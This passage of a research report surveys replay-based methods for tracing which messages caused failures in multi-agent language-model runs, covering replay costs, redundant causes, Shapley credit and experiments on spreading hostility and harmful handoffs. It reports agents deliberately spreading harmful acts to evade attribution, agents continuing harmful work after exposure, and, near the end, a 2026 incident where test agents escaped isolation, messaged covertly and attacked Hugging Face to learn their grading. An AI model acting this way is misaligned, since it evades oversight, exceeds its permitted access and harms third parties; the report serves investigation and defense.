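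The usual remedy is to make the hardware add numbers in one fixed order regardless of batch size, which is slower. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second in normal mode. When one of the 11 required exact repeatability, the whole batch used the slower arithmetic, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, checks it in blocks with fixed-order arithmetic, and redoes any part that fails, so the extra work is done only for requests that need repeatability. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 percent from fixed-order arithmetic. By filling every batch to the same size while the model generates text, they achieved 15 to 324 percent more output than fixed-order systems.

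Modes designed for exact repetition do not always achieve it. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. One test, especially relevant to replays, compares the scores a model computes while writing a text with those it computes when reading the same text back in one pass, as happens when an investigator restores an agent's context. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in all 384 comparisons and the fourth in only 3. On Gemma 3 4B, the four matched in between 3 and 192. The researchers' own system, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and all kinds of test, and its engine comes with a computer-checked proof. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable mode, but more slowly than SGLang's repeatable mode and either program's normal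 mode.

These guarantees hold only for a fixed model, hardware and software version. A developer who wants exact coupled replays after an incident must therefore have run the agents in a repeatable mode, saved the states of the random number generators, and kept the same setup available.

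## How the number of replays grows

The four-agent example is cheap to investigate because it has one suspect post and three agents to re-run. A real log may contain dozens of suspect posts, each of which influenced a hundred agents. If the investigator removes one post at a time, the cost is

```
model calls = posts tested × replays per post × affected agents × calls per agent
```

where a call is one request to a language model. With 50 posts, 20 replays of each removal, 100 affected agents and 40 calls per agent, that makes

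```
50 × 20 × 100 × 40 = 4,000,000 calls
```

Twenty control replays add 20 × 100 × 40 = 80,000 calls. If each call costs one cent, the whole investigation costs about $41,000.

All 50 tests can share the same control replays only if they restart the same agents from the same point. This is possible, for example, if all 50 posts were on the board before any of those agents opened it. If the posts appeared at different times, each test may need its own control replays, which would bring the total to nearly 8 million calls.

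All 50 comparisons also use the same control replays, so if C happens to delete the database unusually often in those 20 replays, every post will look more harmful than it is. A common statistical rule is to multiply the size of a shared control group by the square root of the number of comparisons, which here is about seven. Running 140 control replays instead of 20 raises the total number of calls by 12 percent and, if outcomes vary equally with and without the post, cuts the variance of each measured difference by about 43 percent.

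The price of a call also rises during a run, because the agent rereads its whole context each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 40,000 tokens on the 40th call and 820,000 over all 40 calls. Cached text usually costs less, but according to a study cited in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, it still accounted for about 59.5 percent of agents' estimated costs.

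### Chains and boards

The number of affected agents depends on which agents read which messages. Suppose 700 agents work in 100 separate chains of seven, and each agent reads only the message from the one before it. Removing a message then affects at most six agents, so a replay takes at most 240 calls. If all 700 agents read one board instead, removing an early post affects the other 699 after a single round, and a replay takes about 28,000 calls. Reusing unchanged outputs therefore avoids most of the calls in the chains but almost none on the board.

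The gap widens if the investigator tests one message from every agent. In the chains, an average of three agents come after each message, so testing all 700 messages requires 2,100 agent re-runs. On the board, each test re-runs the other 699 agents, for a total of 700 × 699, or about 489,000. Doubling the number of agents, with chains of the same length, doubles the first total and roughly quadruples the second.

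### Sampling instead of listing every history

With many agents, there are too many possible histories for an investigator to work out every one instead of using random replays. If each of n agents can write any of r messages, there are rⁿ possible histories. With three options and 100 agents, that is about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and real agents have far more than three options.

Sampling avoids this problem because its precision depends on the number of replays and not on the number of possible histories. If C deletes the database with probability p, the typical error after K replays is

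```
standard error = √(p(1 - p) / K), which is never more than 1 / (2√K)
```

The error is at most 0.11 with 20 replays and 0.05 with 100, whether the agents could produce a thousand histories or 10⁴⁷. But replays mostly produce common histories, so an outcome that occurs in one run in a thousand has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 100 replays.

### Two posts that were each enough

So far, the number of replays has grown in proportion to the number of posts. It grows much faster if the effect of one post depends on which others are present. Suppose the board in the example holds two posts, M1 and M2, that independently propose deleting the database. A and B react to either post as they did to M, and seeing both has no extra effect.

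| Posts left on the board | Chance that C deletes | Effect of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2 | 0.90 | |
| M1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| M2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.21 | 0.69 |

An investigator who removes posts M1 and M2 one at a time will find that neither removal prevents the deletion, because the posts are redundant causes. Philosophers also call this overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of two fatal shots fired at the same moment. Both of the investigator's findings are correct, and they don't come from the stale-copy problem, because the investigator has re-run every agent.

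Pre-emption, in which one cause stops another that would have had the same effect, has a similar result. Suppose M is the only such post, but another agent, E, was about to propose the deletion when it saw M and decided it had nothing to add. If the investigator removes M, E posts its own proposal, and C still deletes the database with probability 0.9. The log contains no second post that the investigator could have removed along with M.

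But the replay does show E's new post. If the investigator runs it again and holds E to its recorded silence, the chance of deletion falls to 0.21. Holding an agent to its recorded behavior reveals M's effect here, although it hid that effect in the case of stale copies. Both results are correct. M led to the deletion, but a filter that blocked M would not have prevented it.

Many of these methods use a philosophical definition of a cause, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which covers both cases. Something is a cause if removing it changes the outcome while certain other things stay as they actually were. A group of things can also be a cause, as long as no smaller part of the group would be enough. M is therefore a cause when E stays silent, and M1 and M2 are a cause together but not separately.

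Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use this definition to grade the responsibility of agents and machines for an accident:

```
responsibility = 1 / (number of things removed together + number of things held as recorded)
```

The formula uses the smallest numbers that work. It gives M1 and M2 a responsibility of 1/2 each, and M also has a responsibility of 1/2 in the example with E. Responsibilities need not add up to 1. If the deletion had needed both M1 and M2, each would have a responsibility of 1.

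Du and Chen tested methods on simulated robot accidents with known causes. When two commands were each enough to cause an accident, methods that remove one thing at a time had an error of 1.000, compared with zero for *Audita*. The redundant commands account for only part of that gap, because the correct answers also depended on which agents had broken their duties, which the other methods do not consider. Without information about duties, *Audita* had an error of 0.667.

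Agents could exploit redundancy deliberately. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, call this attribution laundering: the agents spread a harmful act among themselves until removing any one of them makes no difference. An investigator who finds no effect should therefore report that no cause was found among the combinations tested, and should not clear anyone. The design includes a simple warning sign:

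```
residual = (effect of removing all - sum of the effects of removing each one alone) / effect of removing all
```

For M1 and M2, the residual is (0.69 − 0) / 0.69 = 1. If both posts had been necessary, it would be (0.69 − 1.38) / 0.69 = −1. Nobody has yet established what values are normal. Agents that engineers duplicated as backups would also give a value near 1.

Single removals seem to mislead more often when agents duplicate each other. Lu and colleagues ranked the agents in small teams by the effect of removing each one, and compared these rankings with those from removing every combination of agents. The average rank correlation was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the type of change tested, and single removals used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. On a benchmark of office tasks where two agents had the same role, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50.

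*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* used teams of four agents to answer medical questions. The correlation fell from 0.44 to zero when every agent had a clone. A message board where many agents repeat the same proposal is probably more like a team with clones than one with separate roles.

Testing every combination of posts is impractical on all but small boards. Fifty posts form 1,225 pairs, and at 80,000 calls per pair, testing them all would take 98 million calls. Removing pairs would still miss cases where any one of three posts was enough to produce the outcome, because one of the three would always remain. Fifty posts have about 10¹⁵ possible subsets. Du and Chen note that deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every large case.

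### Dividing the credit

If M1 and M2 together raised the chance of deletion by 0.69, the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives each post's share of that increase. A post's share is the change it makes when the posts are added one at a time to an empty board, averaged over all possible orders.

| Order | Added by M1 | Added by M2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1, then M2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| M2, then M1 | 0 | 0.69 |
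| Average | 0.34 | 0.34 |

For n posts, let v(S) be the chance of deletion when only the posts in the set S are on the board and every affected agent acts anew. The credit of post i is

```
credit(i) = sum over all sets S without i of
            |S|! × (n - |S| - 1)! / n!  ×  [v(S with i) - v(S)]
```

Here |S| is the number of posts in S, and n! is the number of ways to order n posts. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the posts in S come before i. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which applies the rule to the actions in a run, points out that the credits always add up to the total effect. The effects of single removals don't always do so, since for M1 and M2 they add up to zero.

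Lu and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for teams of four to six agents. That is not possible for 50 posts, which have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, so the investigator has to sample some of them:

1. Put the posts in a random order.
2. Start with none of them on the board, then add them one by one, running the agents after each addition.
3. Credit each post with the change in the outcome when it was added.
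4. Repeat with other orders and average the credits.

Shah pairs every random order with its reverse, so a post added early in one is added late in the other. For M1 and M2, one such pair covers both orders. In Shah's artificial model, the method gave the two jointly responsible steps credits of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step almost none. The three credits added up to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

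When the same set of posts comes up in several orders, Shah's method runs the agents again each time rather than reusing the earlier result. Reused results would be identical, which would make the credits seem more certain than they are. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off. Storing one result for each set is faster and makes the credits add up exactly, but it hides the model's randomness. Averaging several results makes the credits more stable but does not guarantee that they add up.

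Sampling makes the calculation possible, but it still takes many calls. Suppose the investigator runs one replay after each addition. One order of 50 posts then takes 51 replays, or 204,000 calls, and 100 orders take about 20 million. If about half of the replays end in a deletion, each credit has a margin of error of about 0.14. But if the 50 posts share a total effect of 0.69, the average credit is only 0.014. Reducing the margin of error to that size would take 100 times as many orders, or about 2 billion calls. Narrowing the list to a few posts first makes more sense.

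The Shapley value also leaves out information the investigator may need. If M1 and M2 had both been necessary, with the same total effect, each would again receive 0.34. But removing either post would then have prevented most deletions, whereas in the original case removing only one would have prevented none. In neither case is 0.34 the effect of filtering out M1.

To tell the two cases apart, the investigator can calculate the interaction between the posts. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a method for analyzing robots controlled by AI models, uses this formula and averages the result over different sets of other inputs:

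```
interaction = v(M1 and M2) - v(M1 only) - v(M2 only) + v(neither)
```

The result is −0.69 for the redundant posts and 0.69 for posts that were both necessary.

A post's credit also depends on what else is on the list. If M2's author had posted the same proposal again, M1's credit would have fallen from 0.34 to 0.23, and that author would have received 0.46 for the two copies.

### Removing groups and narrowing down

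The investigator can use fewer replays by first removing all 50 posts at once. If that has an effect, the investigator removes each half separately, then splits the half whose removal has an effect, and so on. Six rounds of halving are enough to reduce 50 posts to one. If a single post was responsible, this search takes at most 13 sets of 20 replays, or about 1 million calls instead of 4 million.

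If M1 and M2 are in different halves, removing either half alone will not prevent the deletion. Removing all 50 posts did prevent it, so the investigator at least learns that some of the posts are redundant. The next step could be to test which posts are enough to produce the deletion, instead of which removals prevent it.

Programmers use delta debugging to find the part of an input that makes a program fail. The technique tests one part of the input at a time, discards the rest if the failure still occurs, and stops when every remaining item is necessary for the failure. According to *DDOR* (2026), it began as a way to find which change had broken a working program. *DDOR* uses it to find the words that make a model refuse a harmless request.

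Delta debugging could replay the run with only the half of the board's posts that contains M1. C would still delete the database, so the method would discard the other half, which contains M2, and end with M1 alone. M1 is a sufficient cause but not the only one, so the investigator should remove it from the board permanently and repeat the search, which would then find M2. The search is over when removing the posts found so far has the same effect as removing all 50.

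*SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten agents' instructions, states that adding items must never undo the result. Boards may not meet this condition, because if one post proposes the deletion and another warns against it, removing both could have no effect even though each matters. Randomness can also make an early round discard the responsible post by mistake. If each of six rounds has an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, all six succeed only 26 percent of the time.

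*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) provides good evidence that group removal works for a single model's context. It measured how much removing each part of a text lowered the probability of the model's recorded answer, starting with whole paragraphs and then removing single sentences from the paragraphs that mattered most. On questions from one dataset, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. Combined with smaller models and stored computations, the approach was more than 300 times as fast as removing every part separately. However, the method assumes that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the effects of removing its parts. It would discard both M1 and M2 if they were in different paragraphs. The model also wrote nothing new in these tests, so the speedup does not carry over directly to replays.

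Another option is to remove a random half of the posts in every replay. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes ContextCite, a method for single models that removes random parts of a text and fits a simple statistical model to the results. For the 50 posts, 1,000 replays would take the same 4 million calls as before. Each post would be absent from about 500 replays instead of 20, and present in the rest. The largest possible margin of error for each post would fall from about 0.31 to about 0.06.

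This design also detects some redundancy. M1 matters in the half of the replays that lack M2, so its measured effect would be about 0.34. But with ten copies of M, each would matter only when the other nine were absent, which happens in one replay in 512. The agents would also read a much emptier board than the original, which could change their behavior.

### Stopping early

The investigator can run fewer than 20 replays for a post that plainly makes little difference. In the example, the investigator could run five replays without the post and drop it from the search if C still deletes the database in at least four. This rule would drop 92 percent of posts that have no effect, and would wrongly drop a post like M less than 1 percent of the time. If one of the 50 posts has M's effect and the others have none, the search would take about 325 replays on average instead of 1,000. However, the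 rule would often miss weaker effects, and it would drop M1 and M2, just as a full set of single removals would.

Stopping as soon as a result looks significant is riskier. Someone who checks the data five times at the 5 percent level and stops at the first significant result will raise a false alarm about 14 percent of the time. Tests designed for repeated checking avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

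Some methods for estimating Shapley values save work by stopping partway through an order once the outcome is close to its final value, and giving the remaining items no credit. Shah avoids this because it can miss a decisive step late in the order.

### Cheaper stand-in models

The investigator could also run the replays on a smaller model than the one the agents used. In *AttriBoT*, small models from the same family were good enough for a first selection. The half of the text they kept contained 90 percent of the parts that mattered most to the large model.

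Other results are less encouraging. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models yes-or-no questions about short texts, removed one sentence at a time, and measured how well one model's results predicted another's on a scale from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.72 for confidence in the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences, so two models can agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text.

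Examining a smaller model's attention patterns, which show how strongly it links each word to the others, didn't help much either. These patterns were very similar across the open models but explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the effects of removing sentences.

The best stand-in is not necessarily the model that most often takes the same action. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) tested how well various models could identify the information behind an agent's recorded action. Two small Granite models reproduced the action much less often than the agent's own model did, but with the paper's method they were better at finding that information.

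All three experiments used single models. In a group, if the smaller model is slightly less likely to repeat a proposal, one that spread among the original agents may not spread in the replay. The smaller model can be used to choose which posts to test first, but the test requires the original model.

### Predicting which events are worth replaying

Finally, the investigator could predict the most influential events from the log and replay only those. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, by Cha, Weon and Kang, makes this prediction without calling a language model. The method turns the log into a graph of messages, memory entries and tool calls. It then computes 13 features of each event, such as how central the event is in the graph, how new its content is and whether the agents disagreed. A series of small decision trees uses these features to rank the events.

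The researchers trained the trees on the results of replays. They removed one event at a time, replayed the rest of the run without randomness, and scored how much the outcome and the course of the run changed. The data covered 163,815 events in 37 groups of runs. The main measure, recall at five, is the share of the top-ranked events in replay that are among the method's five choices.

| Way of choosing five events | Recall at five | Replays per run |
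|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.45 | 0 |
| Most central in the graph | 0.65 | 0 |
| Simple weighted sum of the features | 0.73 | 0 |
| Decision trees, on groups of runs not used in training | 0.93 | 0 |
| Limited search with actual replays | 0.91 | 11.8 |

The improvement from 0.73 to 0.93 came from letting the importance of each feature depend on the other features. In runs that used programming tools, for example, the decisive event was often a tool call far from the center of the graph. The trees found all of these events, which the weighted sum missed.

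These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a message board. Random choices already had a recall of 0.45, so the task was much easier than finding one post among thousands. Most of the runs were adapted from question-answering, mathematics, summarization and programming datasets, not recorded from agents at work. On runs from a small live model, an earlier version's ranking correlated with the replay results at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.29 for centrality.

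The training labels are a more basic limitation, because the researchers removed only one event at a time. Two redundant posts would both have received low scores for their effect on the outcome, and the trees would have learned to rank such posts low. Replays without randomness also cannot show how often an event matters.

*Semantic Cooperative Games* estimates Shapley values from a single log by having a language model identify which earlier statements each later one relied on. In the teams of four, its rankings had a correlation of 0.67 with the exact ones, and it needed one run instead of 15. But it too can miss redundancy. In one case, two agents both correctly identified a tropical disease, and either answer would have been enough, but the method credited only one of the agents.

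Predictions like these can make most of the replays unnecessary if the investigator checks the posts they rank low. Replaying the removal of each of the five highest-ranked posts out of 50 takes 400,000 calls instead of 4 million. With another 160,000 calls, the investigator can remove all five together in one set of replays and all 50 in another. If removing all 50 lowers the chance of deletion further than removing the five, at least one of the 45 low-ranked posts also matters.

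## Experiments that changed one message and re-ran the agents after it

Several research groups have changed one thing in a run of language-model agents and re-run the later steps. What such an experiment shows about a case like post M depends on what the researchers changed, which agents they re-ran, how often they repeated the run, how they dealt with chance, and what they found. Most groups wanted to repair a failed task, and their designs suit that purpose better than an investigation. The experiment closest to a removal replay is about hostility in online discussions.

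### A hostile first reply

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had agents discuss 200 posts from a political forum on Reddit. They ran the discussion of each post twice with the same random seed, instructing the first agent to reply with hostility in one run and constructively in the other. All the other agents had the same neutral instructions in both runs and wrote every message anew.

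A program called Detoxify scored each message's toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers left the first agent's messages out of the average because those would differ even if they influenced no one. In a chain of replies where every agent could read the whole discussion, the other agents' messages averaged 0.27 after a hostile first reply and 0.001 after a constructive one.

This difference is a total effect. The shared seed probably did little once the first replies differed, so any one pair of discussions could still have diverged partly by chance. The average over 200 pairs is much better evidence, and the statistical test treated each pair as one observation.

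The effect was smaller in branching discussions, at 0.11 where each message received three replies and 0.02 where each received five. Wang and colleagues attribute this to dilution by the many non-hostile messages that an agent in a branching discussion also reads. When the hostile agent posted repeatedly, the effect in these two settings rose to 0.23 and 0.06.

The researchers also varied what each agent could read. When agents saw only the message they were answering, the last message in the chain had a toxicity score of just 0.02 after a hostile start, so the hostility had nearly disappeared. When they saw the whole discussion, the last message scored 0.14. A running summary, given along with the message they were answering, preserved the hostility just as well, with a score of 0.15. Yet every summary scored below 0.5, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic, so an investigator who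 searched the agents' memories for hostile wording would have found nothing to remove.

Summaries had a weaker effect when agents read nothing else. They raised the toxicity of later messages by 0.01 to 0.10, depending on how the researchers averaged.

Cleaning the hostile messages before an agent summarized them worked much better than cleaning the summaries afterwards. The paper measures hidden influence as the difference in toxicity between the two versions, counting only messages that agents wrote after reading a summary that had passed the filter. Rewriting any summary that scored too high reduced this difference only from 0.14 to 0.09, while cleaning the hostile messages first reduced it to less than 0.001.

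These figures come from GPT-4o mini. With Llama 3.1 8B, a hostile start had a similar average effect, 0.13, but the hidden influence was only 0.015, about twice its standard error. The finding about summaries may therefore depend heavily on the model.

The experiment differs from a removal replay in two ways. The comparison version contains a constructive first reply instead of no reply, so the result measures the effect of the reply's hostility rather than the effect of having a reply at all. The researchers also started every discussion from the beginning, so they did not have to restore a group of agents from a log.

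### Repairing failed runs

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edited messages in failed runs of small agent teams. Most of these teams have an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work and instructs the others, such as a web-browsing agent. A language model reads the log, picks a step that may have caused the failure, and writes a better instruction or plan for that point. The software then loads the saved state, inserts the edit and lets the whole team continue from there. The researchers ran each edit three times.

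| Source of the tasks | Edits tested | Runs that succeeded | Explanation confirmed | Explanation refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, all levels (general questions) | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 24% | 29% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | not measured | not measured | not measured |

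DoVer counts an explanation as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly followed the edit but came hardly any closer to the solution. In one task, the team had to find the arrival time of a Florida train. The language model guessed that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, so the edit told the agent to open it. The agent had already opened the file, and it failed again after following the instruction, so the explanation was wrong.

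Many results were inconclusive because the agents could not carry out the edit. In one task, the edit was an instruction for the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page instead. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three tasks that had been inconclusive. Removing a post avoids this problem because it doesn't require any agent to follow an instruction.

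Chance is a bigger problem because the main results compare the edited runs with the recorded failures rather than with control replays, and some of the teams would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without the edit. Two other repair methods rescued none of the 26 failed runs on the GAIA tasks from all levels. But both start from the end of the failed run, so their results don't show how often a team would succeed if it resumed from the middle with nothing changed.

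Another of the paper's experiments allows a rough estimate of how often useless edits would pass the two-of-three test by chance. When a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the edits for the same GAIA tasks, 11.3 percent of the runs succeeded. Runs without any edit would have succeeded no more often than that, unless Qwen3-8B's edits did harm. At that rate, about 4 percent of useless edits would pass if every task were equally likely to succeed by luck, and about 11 percent if all the lucky successes came from a few easy tasks. GPT-4o's edits passed 16 percent of the time, so some of the confirmed explanations are probably right, but chance could account for a large share of them.

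An edit can reliably rescue a run without being at the step that caused the failure, because a good instruction can make up for a mistake elsewhere. Ma and colleagues also question whether a failure has a single responsible step. They reviewed 29 failures from the Who&When benchmark, in which people had marked the step at fault, and considered the marked step uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several plans one after another, and each plan may have gone wrong in its own way. Correcting any one attempt might then have prevented the failure, which would make each error necessary for it. With the redundant posts M1 and M2, by contrast, correcting only one changes nothing.

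Unclear labels also make it harder to judge how well models read logs. GPT-5 identified the marked step in 53 percent of the failures the reviewers considered clear, but in only 7 percent of the uncertain ones.

DoVer needs teams that work in turns and can restart from saved states. A replay certificate like the one Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose would show how closely DoVer's restored teams match the originals. Ma and colleagues did not consider logs of agents that act at the same time, as agents on a message board do.

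*CausalFlow* works on single agents and tests every step before the final answer instead of one suspected step. A model writes three corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them succeeds. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 43 percent.

The researchers ran the corrected version for the 201 repairs on programming tasks. For the 181 repairs on two sets of tasks that required web searches, they had a model predict whether the corrected version would have succeeded, without running it. The paper's main text lists the remaining 173 repairs, on mathematics problems, as predicted, but an appendix lists them as run.

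The predictions may still be fairly good. The researchers manually checked about 30 predicted repairs from each of two sets of web-search tasks, and accepted 91 percent in one set and 86 percent in the other.

A greater concern is that the model writing the corrections was given the right answer to the task, with instructions not to use it directly. The full method repaired 21.9 percent of failures on SealQA Hard, one of the web-search sets. Without the answer, that rate fell by 21 percentage points, so nearly all of those repairs may have depended on the answer.

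A successful repair is weak evidence about what caused a failure. On the programming tasks, Self-Refine, an older method that has the model criticize and rewrite its own answer, repaired 80 percent of the failures, while *CausalFlow* repaired 41 percent. If a general second attempt succeeds that often, a success after correcting one step may have little to do with which step was chosen. *CausalFlow* did make smaller changes, which helps an engineer who wants to keep the rest of a program as it was.

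In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used replays of runs from six multi-agent systems to produce training data. For each failed run, a model that knows the right answer corrects the first step, and the system runs all the later steps again. If the run still fails, the model corrects the second step of the original run instead, and so on. The first step whose correction leads to success is labeled as the cause of the failure.

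The algorithm tries each corrected step once, without control replays, and stops at the first success, so a chance success can make it select a step that is too early. Suppose the real error is at step 10, and a run resumed from any earlier step has a 10 percent chance of succeeding even though the correction there is irrelevant. The algorithm would then select one of the first nine steps in 61 percent of cases (1 − 0.9⁹). The rule in Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* tends instead to select a step that is too late.

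Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on more than 2,000 runs labeled in this way or by inserting errors. On Who&When, it was up to 18 percent better than much larger models at finding the cause of a failure, and its feedback improved the performance of existing agent systems by 5 to 14 percent. The labels are evidently useful for training, but an investigator explaining a single failure needs more certainty, because averaging over thousands of runs does not correct a wrong label on any one of them.

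### Adding an error to a successful run

Researchers can also insert an error into a run that succeeded and see whether it now fails, so they know in advance where the error is. Zhang and colleagues produced part of their data this way, and Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used the method for all 12,326 failed runs in their benchmark *Who&When Pro*. The runs come from 26 older benchmarks and include both single agents and teams. Each label gives the agent that made the error, the step where it occurred and the kind of error.

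To make a failed run, the software replays a successful run exactly up to the chosen step and then inserts the error. If it regenerated the whole run with an error planned for step 8, the first seven steps would also come out differently, and one of them might be the real reason for the failure. Exact replay rules this out, and a removal replay keeps everything before any agent read M for the same reason. *AgenTracer*'s procedure, as its paper defines it, also changes only the chosen step and what follows.

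Even with exact replay, chance affects the steps after the error. *Who&When Pro* keeps only errors that turn a success into a failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark to train a diagnosis method. But a successful run may also fail when an agent resumes it from step 8 without the error. If that happened 20 percent of the time, an error that made no difference would have a 20 percent chance of entering the benchmark as the cause of a failure. Control replays from the same step would show how common such false labels are.

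Keeping only the failures also hides how often an error of a given kind does any damage. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) avoids this in its tests of agents that search for information in several rounds. It inserts a fault, runs the later steps live, and reports both the share of runs that recovered and how often a diagnosis method found the fault in the runs that stayed wrong. Someone investigating M needs a figure like the share that recovered, because M's effect depends on the runs that end well as much as on those that end badly.

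Inserted errors can also be easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested a simple classifier that reads each step's reasoning separately. It found the faulty step in 95 to 100 percent of runs from the two agent systems in *Who&When Pro* that record reasoning. In one of these systems, the text-game player ALFAgent, runs contain no reasoning after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 found the error in only 58.8 percent of ALFAgent's runs. High scores on the benchmark may therefore reflect skill at noticing inserted text.

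If a classifier can recognize inserted text so easily, agents in a removal replay may also react to inserted text because it looks out of place. A neutral post that replaces M should therefore resemble the other posts on the board in style and format.

### Changing a whole agent or its history

Lu and colleagues changed agents instead of messages. For each task, they ran the full team, then ran it again from the beginning with one or more agents changed. To measure the effects, they used 100 tasks from each of four benchmarks and ran each version of a team three times. The full team's fresh runs serve as controls.

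The results depended heavily on the kind of change. In a medical team built on GPT-5-mini, giving three agents a different model raised the team's score on ethical questions by 4 percentage points and left its diagnostic accuracy unchanged. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. In teams with an orchestrator, measuring credit by removing agents assigns most of it to a few agents, because the team cannot work without them. Replacing the agents' models instead spreads the credit more evenly.

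A test that doesn't match the intended remedy can lead to a worse result. The researchers wanted to find the agent whose instructions were most worth improving. The improved team solved 44.2 percent of the tasks on average when they chose that agent by the effect of removing agents, and 48 percent when they chose it by the effect of improving each agent's instructions. By the same logic, an investigator deciding whether to add a correction below posts like M should test adding the correction, not deleting the post.

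Wu and colleagues changed the history of a single agent in RogueHandoff-20, their set of 20 scenarios, giving it a normal task, a direct harmful request or a fragment of harmful work to continue. The tools, starting state and harmful goal were the same for the request and the fragment, so the comparison between those two is fairly well controlled. They counted only new prohibited actions that the agent carried out, as recorded in a log it could not alter.

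Each model configuration ran each scenario once per condition. Harm in 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks therefore means zero or one harmful run out of 20, and harm in 40 to 95 percent after exposure means 8 to 19. Even a rise from 1 to 8 is unlikely to be due to chance, since it would have a probability of about 2 percent if exposure made no difference. But zero harmful runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14 percent, so the experiment provides little information about how rarely an agent starts harmful work by itself.

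Only one agent acted anew, and no other agent read what it did afterwards. Wu and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a cascade. They propose an epidemic model in which harmful behavior can spread widely if

```
agents reached by each affected agent × chance that each adopts the behavior  >  1
```

Each affected agent would have to reach more than 2.5 others on average at an adoption rate of 40 percent, and slightly more than one at 95 percent. A message board with hundreds of readers would easily exceed both thresholds if its posts were as persuasive as the fragments in the experiment, but its posts are probably less persuasive.

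### Comparing the designs

Some newer work on single failures includes controls. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), *ReplayRCA* compares each changed action with a "placebo" control, in which the software restores the same state and repeats the original action. A method called AED also retries the original action where the system supports it. *ReplayRCA* gives credit for a change that works but does not treat it as proof that the failure began there.

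*Introspecter*, software for editing conversations between agents, lets a researcher change an agent's state in the middle of a debate and rerun the rest.

| Study | What changed | What ran again | Repeats | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | First agent's instructions, hostile or constructive | All later agents | 200 pairs of discussions | Constructive version with the same seed | Toxicity of later messages 0.27 against 0.001 |
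| Ma and colleagues | One instruction or plan | The whole team from that point | 3 per edit | The recorded failure | 18 to 49% of edited runs succeeded |
| *CausalFlow* | One step of a single agent | Later steps, or a model's prediction of the outcome | 3 corrections per step | The recorded failure | 43% of failures repaired |
| Zhang and colleagues | One action, corrected or spoiled | All later steps | 1 per corrected step | The recorded outcome | Over 2,000 labeled failures |
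| *Who&When Pro* | One inserted error | The steps after it | 1 kept run per error | The successful original, replayed exactly up to the error | 12,326 labeled failures |
| Lu and colleagues | A whole agent | The whole team from the start | 3 per version of the team | New runs of the full team | Removing and replacing agents give different results |
| Wu and colleagues | One agent's history | That agent only | 1 per scenario and condition | A normal task and a direct request | Harm in 0 to 5% of normal tasks, 40 to 95% after exposure |

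Most of these studies look for a change that makes a single agent or a small team succeed or fail at a task. That is the right approach for an engineer who needs a working system.

Only the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues re-ran a whole group of agents and compared it with new runs of an unchanged or neutral version. Lu and colleagues used teams of four to six agents, and Wang and colleagues' largest discussions had about 40 messages. None of the seven studies removed one item that hundreds of agents had read and compared the result with control replays. The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues came closer in scale, with 720 agents in each world, but it hid all the recommendation counts at once and started every world from the beginning instead of from the log of a failure.

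## What a replay of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident would need

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a service that supplied their software packages. Wijk and colleagues count more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board up to July 13. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how OpenAI would grade their work. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, and a week later OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

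### Which post to remove

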